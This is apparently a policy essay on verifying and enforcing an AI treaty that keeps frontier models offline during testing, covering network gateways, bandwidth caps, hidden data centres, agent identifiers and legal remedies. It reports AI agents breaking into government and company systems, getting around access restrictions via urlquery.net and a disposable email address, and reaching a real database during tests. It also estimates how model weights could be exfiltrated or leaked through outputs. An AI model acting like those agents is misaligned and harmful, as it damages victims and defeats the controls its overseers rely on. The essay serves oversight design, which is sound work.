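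A treaty would be easier to check if it required physical separation. Inspectors can confirm fairly quickly that no cable leaves a room. Confirming that software blocks every improper use of a cable requires access to the software, expertise in how it works, and a new inspection after each update. Physical separation would be less convenient for developers, who would have to carry in software packages by hand, but they would also have to show inspectors less.

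Staff can help detect violations that equipment misses. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes well suited to revealing whether employees follow security practices that plainly affect their daily work. An engineer who runs tests, for example, knows whether the test machines can download a package from outside. Baker and colleagues want these programmes to be confidential and narrow, so that employees can report a violation without revealing trade secrets.

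Interviews and whistleblowing work best when many people know about a violation and feel little loyalty to those responsible. This seriously limits their use against a state running a secret project, but matters less in an ordinary company that has made a mistake. An inspector who had interviewed the OpenAI team that noticed agents getting online in late May would quite possibly have learned more than the company's managers knew.

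### What passes over the permitted links

Most data centres will keep some links, because a model that serves the public has to receive questions and send answers. The network taps in the RAND study mainly record traffic between the chips inside a data centre, and inspectors then compare these records with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a gateway at the edge of the site, through which all traffic in and out must pass.

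The gateway computes a hash of everything that crosses it. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and it cannot be used to work out the data. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the company keeps the data. Later the inspectors pick some hashes, and the company must supply the matching data to a secure facility, where agreed programs check it without showing it to the inspectors. If the company has changed or deleted anything, the hashes will not match. The gateway also standardises the timing and technical labels of the traffic so that neither side can use them to pass hidden messages.

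Rival governments would have trouble agreeing on a processor that both trust, and the design does not need one. Passive splitters divide the light in the optical cables and give each side a copy of the signals it needs to check the other side's equipment. The inspectors learn very little directly, but the company has to store all its traffic for as long as the agreement requires.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. So far they have only simulated it, at about 39 megabits a second. A single typical link at the edge of a data centre carries about 2,500 times as much. They point out that commercial equipment already processes traffic at such speeds, so reaching them looks more like an engineering task than a basic obstacle.

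Even with a complete record, inspectors would still have to find the few entries that matter. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in 1,000 were misreported, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of revealing it, however much traffic there is. Random checks are therefore good at detecting systematic fraud but not rare accidents. Six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed were involved in its three incidents. A random sample of 3,200 runs would have had only about a 13% chance of including any of the six. Anthropic would have had to sample more than 55,000 for a 95% chance, so it was right to review them all.

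Random checks also detect a problem only after it has happened. With them, Australia might have learned of the Medicare break-in less than three months afterwards, but they could not have prevented it. To stop an agent, somebody has to monitor it while it works. In practice the company will do this, using automatic systems that read the agent's actions, and inspectors could check how well those systems perform. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has done something similar at Anthropic. In 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the company's internal agent monitoring and security systems, and found several new vulnerabilities.

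Scher and Thiergart consider monitoring every running copy of a model critical to many kinds of agreement, but difficult because inspectors have to know of every copy. They suggest securing the model's weights so that they cannot leave a particular data centre, and then monitoring that data centre closely. Monitoring a public service this way conflicts with privacy, because the traffic includes customers' conversations. Automatic checks in a secure facility would reduce the intrusion. But if the company knows the exact checks in advance, it can prepare for them, and otherwise it has to worry about what else they might extract. Baker and colleagues propose restricting the result to very little information, so that even a check that secretly looked for something else could not extract much.

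### Whether the weights have left

The bandwidth limits in MIRI's earlier draft treaty are meant to prevent training, but they also make it slower to copy a model's weights out of a data centre. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but have only a slow link to everything else. Scher and Thiergart think this setup needs only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access and monitoring. Inspectors would not have to see any code.

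Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, which is eight trillion bits, and the only link out of the site carries one megabit a second. Copying the weights would take eight million seconds, or about 93 days, even if the link carried nothing else. Text is much smaller. At four bytes per token, the same link could carry about 31,000 tokens a second, enough for the output of more than 300 agents writing 100 tokens a second each. Chatbot services often wrap every token in about 200 bytes of packaging, according to Cankaya and colleagues. That would cut the rate to about 600 tokens a second, which is still enough for several agents to work without interruption.

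In the hour that the Medicare break-in took, the link could have carried about 112 million tokens but less than 0.05% of the weights. The cap would therefore do a lot to prevent theft of the weights, but it wouldn't help prevent a break-in. It might slow down an agent that had to read large web pages, since a two-megabyte page would take 16 seconds to load, but a ten-kilobyte page of plain text would take less than a tenth of a second.

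Inspectors who visited every month would have several chances to notice the copying in 93 days. They would have less time with smaller models. Anthropic ran a compressed version of Llama 4 Maverick with four bits per weight, which is about 200 gigabytes and would take less than 19 days to copy. A treaty would have to set the cap according to the smallest model it was meant to protect.

The cap would suit a test environment that needs a narrow link, but not a large data centre that serves the public. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. Sending that much text would take almost 13 gigabits a second, even without packaging, and a link of that size could carry a terabyte in about ten minutes. At such a site, inspectors would have to check that the traffic consisted of answers from the declared model.

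Some information could leak out inside the model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, with the checks now available, a large data centre working at full capacity could leak up to 40 megabits a second, or a terabyte in less than three days, in the worst case where the operator controls every answer. The estimate depends on small random differences between repeated runs of a model, which inspectors have to tolerate. Software that gives identical results every time would reduce the leak, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released some for its own models. A test environment with a one-megabit link sends much less text, so at the same rate of leakage per token, a terabyte would take about 80 years.

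A bandwidth cap would make cryptographic proofs slow to send. A FlashProve proof for 1,024 tokens takes up almost 19 megabytes, which would take two and a half minutes to send over the one-megabit link. If every answer needed a proof, the link could carry only about seven tokens a second. The operator could keep the proofs on site for inspectors to check, which would preserve the cap but require more visits.

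A limit on the network also does not stop someone from carrying a storage device out of the building, so inspectors or guards would have to control what people take with them. Baker and colleagues mention a further safeguard, encrypting the weights so that only chips with the required security features can use them. A stolen copy would then be useless on ordinary chips, as long as nobody defeated those features. No method can rule out that someone copied the weights before the checks began. If a company had kept a model on poorly secured machines for a year, inspectors could certify only that no copy had left since they arrived.

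### Resident evaluators and treaty inspectors

AI companies have recently begun to let outsiders work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started to receive access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may object to these publicly.

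According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares this arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave, whereas METR works at Anthropic by agreement. CNA also notes that experts worry about the independence of evaluators picked by the companies they evaluate. Treaty inspectors would need a right of entry that the company could not withdraw, and someone other than the company would have to select them.

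Treaty inspectors would also need access that Anthropic cannot grant by itself, because it runs its models largely in data centres owned by other companies, such as Amazon and Google. A METR employee with a company laptop can read internal records and talk to staff, who are encouraged to share information, but this access does not include a right to trace cables in an Amazon building. A treaty would therefore have to bind the owners of data centres as well as the developers of models.

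The restrictions on METR's access would affect some checks more than others. Inspectors can find out whether a model's test environment is online without knowing the model's architecture. To check what a public service sends out, they would need some access to customer data, or at least a secure facility that examines the data for them. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, although it may share it when there is a strong enough reason. FlashProve currently hides a model's weights but not its architecture, so using it would reveal the architecture to everyone, while Anthropic does not routinely show it even to METR.

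Treaty inspectors would also need different reporting rules. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. An inspector bound by that rule would be no use to a foreign government, because the company could suppress bad news. METR's own terms are much better, but a treaty inspector would report to governments, probably in confidence, and should be able to give them the facts without company redactions. METR has also proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Inspectors would need these too, since employees are unlikely to describe a security failure frankly with a manager in the room.

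An inspectorate would hold network plans of the world's leading AI companies, making it an attractive target for spies. As of February 2026, METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes security tests and audits at least once a year, regular reviews of who has access, and escalation of any security alert unresolved after 12 hours. These measures are sensible for a nonprofit, but an inspectorate would need to withstand the intelligence services of the states it inspects.

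METR's arrangement would be easiest to copy within one country, or among allies that already share secrets. A government could place its own inspectors in its companies and give other governments their findings. That would not be enough between the United States and China, because neither would rely on the other's inspectors, and neither seems at all likely to give the other's officials the access an employee has. They might accept brief visits to look for cables, together with equipment that reveals only hashes or a pass-or-fail result. The visits could begin as soon as both governments agreed, but somebody still has to build and test the equipment.

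## Finding undeclared systems and tracing agents seen online

Even if inspectors check declared data centres, a state or company may run models on undeclared machines, and an agent may turn up on someone else's computer with no sign of who operates it. Investigators have a good chance of finding a very large hidden site, but an agent can run on a much smaller one. In 2026, victims mostly learned whose agent had broken in only after the operator searched its own records.

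### Looking for hidden computing power

AI chips are the easiest thing to trace. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced ones, and only three firms make the fast memory they need. Because there are so few suppliers, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect in *How to Catch a GPU* that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site. Chips already sold are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would leave about a million unaccounted for.

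An owner's name also does not reveal where a chip is. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house about 15% of the total, though it was looking only for large sites. Scher and Thiergart would still rather track chips than hunt for secret data centres, partly because several small sites can work together on one training run. They suggest that future chips could prove their rough location by answering signals from servers around the world. A signal in an optical cable covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. The chip would sign its answer with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

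Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment, which is hard to hide. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI's researchers identify the cooling units and count their fans, mainly to work out how much power a site uses.

These signs are harder to spot at smaller sites. A data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large chiller plants. It can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers are rare on American commercial buildings of that size, so such a site would stand out. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling looks like ordinary air conditioning.

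Koopmanschap and Barten therefore conclude that investigators would mostly find sites of 10,000 H100s or more, and far fewer below that. They warn that this figure rests on a single analysis, in which a program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed the four smaller ones in its sample. Intelligence agencies may do better. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and show no clear signs. This higher threshold is compatible with the 10-megawatt result, since recognising a data centre in a given picture is easier than finding one in a whole country.

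Electricity records could help investigators find undeclared data centres, because a data centre draws a high, steady load. But so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories, and a 100-kilowatt site would not stand out among millions of ordinary business customers. Investigators also need the electricity company's cooperation, which they are unlikely to get if the state is hiding the site.

All these figures rest on the assumption that nobody is trying to hide. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they consider the upper end difficult. People may then be the best source, because a site that big needs builders, electricians and chip dealers, any of whom might talk. But a small site employs few people and leaves fewer records. Baker and colleagues also treat satellite images as a supplement and consider them less robust than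 whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* is more optimistic. It concludes that several methods together make it highly unlikely that anyone could secretly train a model across many sites. That may well be true of training, which keeps many machines busy for a long time, but running a finished model takes far fewer machines.

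### Why open weights undermine control by site

An advanced AI model can run on only a few chips. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, has weights of about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Nvidia sells these chips in cabinets of 72. A service with many users needs more than eight, and one recommended setup lists 64 or more. Even 64 chips would fit in a site far too small for satellites to reveal reliably. An operator could also rent the chips. The American rule on remote access would not apply even to a Chinese customer who rented eight, because its threshold is about 750 H100s.

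How much this matters depends on how good the models are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, an American model, was 177 days behind. The gap in hacking ability is wider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

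If the models anyone can download stay six to seven months behind the best public models at hacking, they will match the best public models of July 2026 by about January or February 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that tighter chip controls and defences against distillation could widen the gap in general capability to nine months. A nine-month gap in hacking would move the date to April 2027.

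Open models already have some of this ability. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks for about $1,000 each. On a test of command-line work, the earlier GLM-5.2 scored within a point of Claude Opus 4.7, the model that reached a real company's database during Anthropic's tests. The command-line test does not measure hacking directly, so the two models may differ there, but their similar scores suggest that an open model could also cause an incident like the one with Opus.

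The best open models are too large for most people's computers, and those that fit on a single chip score much lower. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that run on consumer hardware caught up with the frontier within a year. The law firm HSF Kramer concludes that restricting models makes little practical difference if similarly capable ones are freely available, and that an agreement would work only if the whole industry joined it internationally.

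Keeping the most capable closed models offline would give defenders several months to repair weaknesses before open models could exploit them. Developers also train open models on thousands of chips, so a treaty that controlled large training sites would slow the next generation of these models, but it could not affect the copies people already have.

### How long it took to identify the agents of 2026

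Once a hidden or private system goes online, investigators can trace it from what it does there. The incidents of 2026 give a rough idea of how long that takes.

| Incident | How the victim found out | Time until the operator identified its own agents | Time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 11–12 | Noticed the attack itself | 8 to 9 days | 9 to 10 days |
| Medicare portal, June 19 | Email from OpenAI | 54 days at most | 96 days |
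| New South Wales bushfire data, June | Not reported | About three months | Two days after that |
| Anthropic's three incidents, the earliest in April | Anthropic contacted them; at least two had noticed nothing | Three to four months for the earliest | About a week after that |

The Hugging Face case was the quickest because the attack was large and the victim was watching. Even so, according to HSF Kramer, the company's investigators could say only that the attacker seemed to use an automated framework of a kind common in security research. OpenAI had the records that could identify the attacker, but it learned of the problem only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly. If Hugging Face had not noticed the attack or had kept it private, the agents might have remained anonymous for much longer.

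In the Medicare case, at least 42 of the 96 days of delay came after OpenAI had logged the incident, so much of the delay had nothing to do with technology. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company admitted it should have notified Australia more promptly. A legal duty to notify could have removed most of those 42 days, but only better monitoring could have helped OpenAI find the incident sooner.

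OpenAI found the New South Wales break-in on a Tuesday, spent 48 hours checking it, and disclosed it that Thursday, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI reveals another Australian government data breach caused by its AI agent*. The agent had taken unpublished bushfire statistics in June. Two days is a reasonable standard for disclosure, but OpenAI had taken about three months to discover the incident.

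The table probably makes tracing look easier than it is, because it includes only incidents that somebody eventually found. Several victims, including Australia, had noticed nothing until the operator contacted them. OpenAI alerted more than 100 organisations, but it is not publicly known how many of them had already noticed its agents.

Outsiders sometimes traced agents without the operator's records. Transluce, an independent research lab, searched the public reports of urlquery.net, a free service that opens a web address in its own browser and publishes what it finds. Agents had apparently used it tens of thousands of times to get around access restrictions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) reports that the researchers found attempts to break into three sites, including one at the University of New Mexico in late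 May. They published the findings on September 23, almost four months after the New Mexico attempt.

Transluce could directly link two of the three attempts to a group of agents that OpenAI had already confirmed as its own, but not the attempt on the university. The lab also found that agents had created a disposable email address and used it to try to register with the service, whose customers can keep their requests private. More successful break-ins may therefore be missing from the public reports. Similar tactics can be weak evidence of who is responsible. Researchers said the tactics in a failed attempt on Library and Archives Canada closely resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Digital Trends notes that there is no concrete proof. Another operator could use the same tactics, perhaps deliberately.

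In the clearest cases, linking the agents to a company depended on the company admitting that they were its own. An anonymous person running a downloaded model would have no reason to admit this.

### Agent identifiers and signed traffic

One proposed remedy is to make agents identify themselves with an agent identifier, a short record sent with an agent's requests that lists its operator, someone to contact if the agent causes trouble, and perhaps the model. Since anyone can copy a name, the record needs a digital signature.

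Engineers have already worked out how to do this for the web. The operator creates two matching keys, publishes one on its website and keeps the other secret. When the agent requests a page, its software uses the secret key to sign a few details, such as the site's address and the time the signature expires. The site then uses the published key to check the signature. Someone who copied the signature could not use it on another site or after it expired. OpenAI announced in 2025 that the ChatGPT agent it offers to customers would sign its requests this way.

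A valid signature proves that someone with the operator's secret key signed the request recently. With one, Australia would have known whom to call on the morning of the Medicare break-in, provided somebody had noticed the agent. A signature does not prove which model the agent used, because the operator supplies that information. It also does not prove that a human approved the agent's actions or that the agent is safe to admit.

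Signatures work only when operators cooperate. An operator who wants to stay hidden can leave the signature out and make the agent look like a person using a browser. A missing signature is weak evidence that a visitor is an agent, because ordinary visitors do not sign their requests either. A website could refuse all unsigned traffic, but then people would also have to identify themselves, even to read about a disease.

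Signatures can also fail when the operator cooperates. The browser or other tool that the company supplies normally adds the signature, so an agent that reaches the internet another way sends unsigned traffic. The agents that used urlquery.net had that service open the pages for them, so the visits would have appeared to come from urlquery.net, not from OpenAI. Similarly, if an agent takes over a stranger's server and continues from there, its traffic appears to come from that server.

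A treaty could partly close this gap by regulating the developer's network as well as the agent. It could require each developer to register the internet addresses its systems use, so that a victim could look up an unfamiliar address. It could also require developers to keep records of outgoing connections for a year and answer foreign governments' enquiries within two days. If a connection was traced to a service like urlquery.net, investigators would need that service's records to identify the developer. These rules would not catch a determined attacker, but nearly all the known incidents of 2026 came from companies that identified themselves once they had investigated.

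### What arms control offers

Weapons inspectors have faced both problems for decades, because states may hide a factory or deny that a weapon was theirs. Three treaties deal with them very differently.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency. A state first declares its nuclear material, and inspectors verify the inventory. They later return to measure the stock and compare it with what has come in and gone out. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret enrichment programme alongside its declared activities. This discovery led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, which more than 140 states have brought into force. Those states also declare sites such as uranium mines and factories for centrifuge parts, and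 inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples. If a state's answers do not match what inspectors find, the agency's board can report the state to the UN Security Council.

Governments could copy much of the nuclear inspection system for AI chips, which are scarce, countable and hard to make. They could declare their stocks, let inspectors check them, and track new chips from the factory. Models would be harder to track. An inventory can reveal that uranium has been removed, but not that weights have been copied, because the originals are still there. Inspectors can also detect an enrichment plant from a few particles on a cloth long after it has closed, whereas a computer that once ran an agent leaves no such trace in the room. The nuclear rules also require full inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. The United States and China have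 accepted inspections at selected sites, but an AI treaty that was so lenient with its two leading states would achieve little.

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further on access. States declare their chemical weapons and relevant industrial plants, and an international organisation in The Hague inspects them routinely. Any party can also request a challenge inspection of any place in another party's territory, declared or not, and the other party may not refuse. The organisation's executive council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country, then has up to 108 hours to let them into the site. The host may cover sensitive equipment, but must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns another way.

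That procedure would suit a large undeclared data centre. If satellite images revealed cooling towers at a building missing from the list, the host would struggle to remove 10,000 chips in five days, especially with inspectors watching the exits. The limits on what inspectors may see would also help protect a company's secrets. The procedure would work less well for a forbidden connection, because an operator can unplug a cable in seconds and erase a disk in minutes, whereas chemicals often leave residues that survive for weeks. Inspectors would need records that the operator could not alter, such as the hashes from a gateway at the edge of a site, but an undeclared site would not have such a gateway.

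No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that requests one risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, may reveal how its spies work, and invites a similar request in return. These risks would apply equally to AI, so an AI treaty should not rely on governments requesting such inspections often.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but provides no inspectors. A state that suspects another of breaking it can consult that state or complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly built up a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned much of its extent only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing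 that it would not catch cheats and would expose defence and business secrets.

An article in War on the Rocks describes the same conflict in AI. Each additional assurance measure may expose valuable information, but limiting that exposure leaves doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more assurance. Better analysis by AI does not remove the conflict, because it makes secrets easier to find as well as violations.

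Biology is the closest comparison for a published model. A small laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a few cells, much as anyone can copy a file without limit, and in both cases the equipment has many harmless uses. Frontier training is easier to detect because it needs thousands of specialised chips, while a biological weapons programme depends on no single product that is so easy to track. Agents that act online also leave records on other people's computers, while a secret stock of bacteria may leave none until someone uses it or has an accident. A ban on certain uses of open-weight models would probably still have to work much like the Biological Weapons Convention, without routine inspections and with evidence mainly from victims' records and insiders willing to talk.

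## Making states and companies comply

Tracing an agent to a laboratory leaves open whether the laboratory's government broke a rule and, if so, what that government must do. Suppose the United States and Australia have joined a treaty that bars frontier models from public networks during training and testing. An agent then enters an Australian hospital's computers, and investigators trace it to an American developer's test environment.

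### Deciding that a rule was broken

International law has no public prosecutor to take over the case. Unless the treaty created a body to decide whether the United States had broken it, Australia would judge that for itself, and the United States would probably disagree. Under the International Law Commission's articles, if Australia retaliated on its own judgment and turned out to be wrong, it would itself be in breach.

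Treaty bodies can reduce this risk, but some have little power. Bird & Bird's *UK signs first legally-binding international treaty governing the safe use of AI* criticises the Council of Europe's AI convention for its vague compliance system, which requires governments to report but sets no strict enforcement criteria. Governments often fail to meet even reporting requirements. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris climate agreement had submitted their latest emissions plans by September 2025, seven months after they were due.

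*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets out a much firmer procedure. The accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that fails, the treaty agency's council can order an inspection by majority vote, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats on this council but no veto. Under the later draft by Scher and colleagues, the American and Chinese vetoes would make it almost impossible to rule against either country.

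Five days is reasonable for deciding who was responsible, but much too long for stopping an agent that can act within an hour. A treaty would also need an emergency contact in each country who has the power to halt a test immediately. Officials might be slow to use that power if they were unsure whose agent it was. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants advised the American president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attribution emerged as a key need for shaping the international response.

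### What the home state must do

If the United States had broken the treaty, it would have to end the breach and repair the harm. In practice, it would order the developer to stop the test, cut the link and preserve its records. It would then investigate whether the developer had carried out the required checks, and punish it if not. Australia could also claim compensation from the United States for the damage the breach caused, and perhaps a formal apology. The OpenAI executive who apologised in Sydney in October was not speaking for the United States.

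Because the treaty would bind only states, the hospital would have to sue the developer under national law. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) proposes three changes to make companies legally responsible for their systems.

A government that acts against a company may face a claim from the company's foreign owners, because many investment treaties let foreign investors take a state to arbitration. *Navigating Cross-border Disputes In The AI Industrial Revolution* (Turner, 2026) reports that the Chinese owner of a Dutch chip manufacturer is seeking up to $8 billion from the Netherlands after the Dutch government intervened on national security grounds. An AI treaty should therefore state that its parties will not treat a lawful order to disconnect a model as a breach of their investment treaties with one another.

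### Countermeasures

If the American government did nothing, Australia could respond in unfriendly but lawful ways, such as expelling a diplomat or ending its contracts with the developer. An injured state may also take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make another state stop or repair a breach. For example, Australia might withhold evidence that a treaty obliges it to give American prosecutors.

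Under the International Law Commission's articles, Australia must ask the United States to comply, announce its planned countermeasure and offer to negotiate before acting. It may skip the last two steps if it has to act urgently to protect its rights. The countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury and as reversible as possible, and it may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. Australia must end it once the United States complies, and must suspend it if the breach has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides.

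Reversibility matters a great deal for AI. If Australian specialists entered the developer's test environment and paused the agent, the developer could later resume the test. Deleting the model's weights, which might have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, would be much harder to justify.

A countermeasure is also lawful only if the state it targets has broken international law. If American officials had enforced the treaty properly and the agent had still got out, Australia could not use one. It would have to plead necessity, which excuses an unlawful act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The act must not seriously harm another state's essential interests. Germany and the Netherlands accept that this plea can apply to cyber operations. Necessity would probably cover disabling an agent that was shutting down intensive care,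 but not one that was copying bushfire statistics.

If the developer had rented the computers in Malaysia, a countermeasure against the United States would not excuse Australia's intrusion into Malaysian territory. Australia would have to show that Malaysia had also broken the treaty, or rely on necessity.

Governments disagree about whether other states may take countermeasures to help an injured state. Estonia argued in 2019 that they may, and France rejected this the same year. The question matters to any country in a dispute with the United States or China, because measures it takes alone may hurt it more than its opponent.

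### Courts and the Security Council

The International Court of Justice could decide which government was right, but it hears a dispute only if both states have consented. They can consent through an agreement for a single case, a clause in a treaty, or a general declaration. Fewer than 80 states, including Australia, have made such a declaration. The United States withdrew its declaration in the 1980s after Nicaragua sued it, and China has not made one. Australia could not take the Medicare case to the court unless the United States agreed.

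The cybercrime treaties would do little to help one state bring another before the International Court of Justice. Under the Budapest Convention, a dispute goes to the court only if both governments agree, and the UN convention lets each party opt out of its clause on the court's jurisdiction. An AI treaty could make that jurisdiction compulsory, though the states most likely to be sued would resist this. Even then, a state that lost might not comply. After the court ruled for Nicaragua against the United States in 1986, the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

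The UN General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion without American consent, as it did on climate change. The opinion would take a couple of years, but governments would then find it harder to argue that the law was unclear.

The Security Council has much stronger powers. If it finds a threat to the peace, it can use Article 41 of the UN Charter to order all members to interrupt, completely or in part, economic relations and postal, telegraphic, radio and "other means of communication" with a country. An order to cut off a single data centre would be a mild use of this power. The Council can also impose general rules. Resolution 1540, from 2004, requires every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution could require every state to keep frontier models offline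 during testing, and no parliament would have to ratify it.

A binding Security Council decision needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto. A permanent member may vote on binding measures against itself, so the United States and China could each block any order concerning their own developers. A general resolution also looks unachievable while the American government rejects international rules on AI. The Council could more easily act against a developer in a small country without powerful allies, which would be useful if developers began moving to such countries to escape regulation.

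### A blacklist for AI

Trager (2026), who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, sees little hope for now of a binding treaty between the United States and China. In *Foreign Affairs* on December 3, he proposed an international standards body that governments could set up without a treaty, perhaps within months. His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering and terrorist financing.

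The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 summit declaration. It has no inspectors in banks. RUSI's *FATF Has Declared War on Fraud* (2026) explains that more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its 40 recommendations and assess one another. Those that fall short may end up on a "grey list", which can deter investment and make banking more expensive. Members must apply extra scrutiny to transactions with countries on the "black list". A bank that mishandles a risky customer can face fines of billions of dollars and lose its access to dollar payments, so many banks stop doing business in those countries.

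In Trager's version, the members would first agree on standards. They could ban the development of models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, require outside evaluations, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision. The body would then assess each country's laws, for example by checking whether American law requires companies to report incidents. Laws are public, so this would not require site visits. Members could refuse AI products from companies with suppliers in listed countries, and stop selling those countries chips, cloud services and the most capable models. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that make advanced chips, Germany could withhold optical equipment, and South Korea could withhold memory chips.

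A rule on connection would fit this system well in principle. Each member would need a law keeping covered models off public networks during training and testing, and a regulator able to enforce it. But reading the law would not have revealed the open connection in Anthropic's tests. Trager also proposes collecting data from the companies that supply computing power, though these data might reveal more about how much computing power a developer uses than about a misconfigured network.

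Wagman (2026) also considers finance a better comparison than nuclear arms control, because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure around the world, whereas nuclear weapons were state programmes with identifiable facilities. Wagman is right about who does the work, but the comparison with finance leaves out how powerful the countries on the FATF's lists are. In June, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), the FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina to its grey list, removed Namibia and Algeria, and kept Iran on its black list.

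Richer countries have been on the grey list too, including Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The most powerful countries have fared better. In 2016, assessors gave the United States the lowest possible rating for the transparency of company ownership, but the FATF did not list it. In 2023, the FATF suspended Russia's membership over the war in Ukraine but did not add it to the black list, although Ukraine had asked it to. The FATF decides by consensus, so a powerful member can protect itself or an ally from being listed.

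An AI list that left out the strongest countries would miss most of the problem. *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* (Ramos, 2026) cites Stanford figures showing that the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025 and China produced 35. Private investment in AI was $286 billion in the United States and $12 billion in China.

The countries that supply the equipment have some power over the United States. Turner reports that Anthropic alone has disclosed about $900 billion in future commitments for computing, most of which presumably depends on foreign-made chips. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military support, and Dutch chipmaking machines contain American parts. An embargo on chips also works more slowly than a bank dropping a customer, which can take a day, because a developer cut off from new chips can keep using its old ones and keep any forbidden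 connection running.

Suppliers may also be tempted to sell anyway. In December 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China in return for a 25% fee (Babic and Wong, 2026). A blacklisted country might also turn to a rival group, such as China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which has 38 members, according to Ramos. The FATF has never had a competitor of that kind.

Conditions on market access would probably work better against American companies. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU members, to admit only AI companies that accept independent audits and testing before release. More than 30 leaders have endorsed the September call for an international AI institution, so there may be enough interest. A company that refused would lose customers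 at once, and no government would have to condemn the United States.

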